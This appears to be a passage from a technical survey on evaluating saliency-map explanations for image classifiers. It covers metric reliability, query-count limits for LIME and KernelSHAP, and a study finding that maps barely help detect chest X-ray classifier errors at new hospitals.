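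In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data so that a classifier learned to tell birds from dogs by the background. The maps they tested, including those from the occlusion methods LIME and SHAP, could reveal this fault but did not reliably reveal that some training images had wrong labels. People who used the maps to judge whether a classifier was fit for sale relied mainly on its predictions.

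*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether maps help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. The maps mostly didn't help, particularly when the shortcut was a blurred background. A map can mark the background without showing that the blur matters. Some maps also pointed to a shortcut that the classifier didn't use. The printed characters in the COVID-19 X-rays were an easier case because they were small, visible and clearly out of place.

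### When the measures disagree

Different measures often rank methods differently. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, extremal perturbations had the best insertion score (70.7%) but the worst average drop (38.1%). Reporting only one of these scores can make the method look like the best or the worst of those compared.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), by Tomsett and colleagues, applies reliability tests from psychology to the measures used to score saliency maps. Internal consistency is how well two measures agree on which maps from one method are good. Inter-method reliability is how closely a measure's scores for different methods rise and fall together from image to image. Both are calculated using rank correlation. Rong and colleagues call the agreement that Tomsett and colleagues found between measures alarmingly low.

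*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes a further test, inter-rater reliability, which treats each image as a rater and measures how consistently the methods are ranked across images. If method A beats method B by 0.4 on 40 images and loses by 0.2 on the other 60, A's average is 0.04 higher even though B is better on most images. Reporting the share of images on which each method wins would show this.

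The 2024 paper calls reliability necessary for validity, but it isn't sufficient, because a measure that always gives higher scores for highlighting the centre of the picture could rank methods very consistently without being valid. Insertion and deletion can also legitimately disagree to some extent, since a region can be enough for a prediction without being necessary, as in the photograph of the seals.

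### How much masked queries can reveal

Even a perfect measure can't rescue a map made from too few queries. LIME and its relative KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, need one run of the classifier for every masked image. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat each run as a message about which $k$ of the picture's $d$ regions matter. Naming them takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits of information. If one run conveys at most $C$ bits, the number of runs $T$ must satisfy roughly

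$$T>\frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac dk .$$

Below the limit, no algorithm can reliably find the right regions, however much computation it uses. If the classifier responds linearly to the mask, with random noise, each run conveys at most $\frac12\log_2(1+\text{signal}/\text{noise})$ bits. When the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the maximum is 3.3 bits.

Suppose the important region covers a twelfth of the picture. If the picture is divided into 60 superpixels, finding the right five takes about 22 bits of information, or at least seven runs. If it is divided into 10,000 pixels, finding the right 833 takes more than 4,000 bits, and 800 runs provide fewer than 2,700. Requiring the region to be compact would leave far fewer candidates and reduce the number of bits needed, which is another reason to prefer smooth masks.

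Karakaya and Ercetin tested explanation maps on a photograph of an astronaut. They knew the map should highlight the face, because their stand-in for a classifier summed the brightness of the face and added some noise. With 800 runs, the explanation found the face when the picture was divided into about 60 superpixels but missed it when the picture was treated as about 10,000 separate pixels. With 300 runs, the maps were good for well under 150 superpixels and failed as the number approached 300. In a smaller simulation, the regressions that imitate LIME and KernelSHAP needed more runs than the best possible algorithm, and the KernelSHAP imitation needed the most.

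The experiments used no trained classifier, so the exact thresholds may not apply to real networks. Real networks respond to combinations of regions, and the simulations suggest that this can cause errors that persist even when the noise is low. By comparison, RISE uses 8,000 masks for ResNet-50 on a grid of only 49 cells. The limit also assumes that each run returns a single number. A gradient-based optimiser receives a value for every mask cell at each step, so the limit does not apply to it, but it is more able to produce adversarial patterns.

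### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

Doctors might use a map to catch a classifier's mistakes, assuming that when a diagnosis is wrong, the map highlights the wrong place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this assumption on 303,768 decisions from each of two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. They trained both networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms.

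They scored each map by the share of its importance that fell on the chest, divided by the chest's share of the image. A value of 1 means the map doesn't favour the chest. They then added this value to an error detector based on the network's confidence. The area under the detector's curve changed by −0.023 to +0.005 for reported findings, and the results rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site.

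For DenseNet-121, the relation reversed between hospitals. At the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, while in Hanoi they were more often right. A detector calibrated at the training hospital therefore did worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them. Differences in the patients' diseases probably explain much of the reversal. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction as Grad-CAM's, so the choice of method doesn't explain it.

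DenseNet-121's confidence was a modest guide to which of its findings were false, but a better one than how closely its maps centred on the chest. In Hanoi, 56.6% of its reported findings were false. Keeping only the half it was more confident in lowered this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps lowered it to 50.3%.

The Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight randomisation test, but their highest point fell on the finding in at most 57.5% of cases at Stanford, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. More accurate maps might do better, and the study didn't test optimised masks. But Chapagai and colleagues point out that even a correct map would look just as plausible for a confident false alarm as for a correct diagnosis, because the false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that looks like disease to the network.
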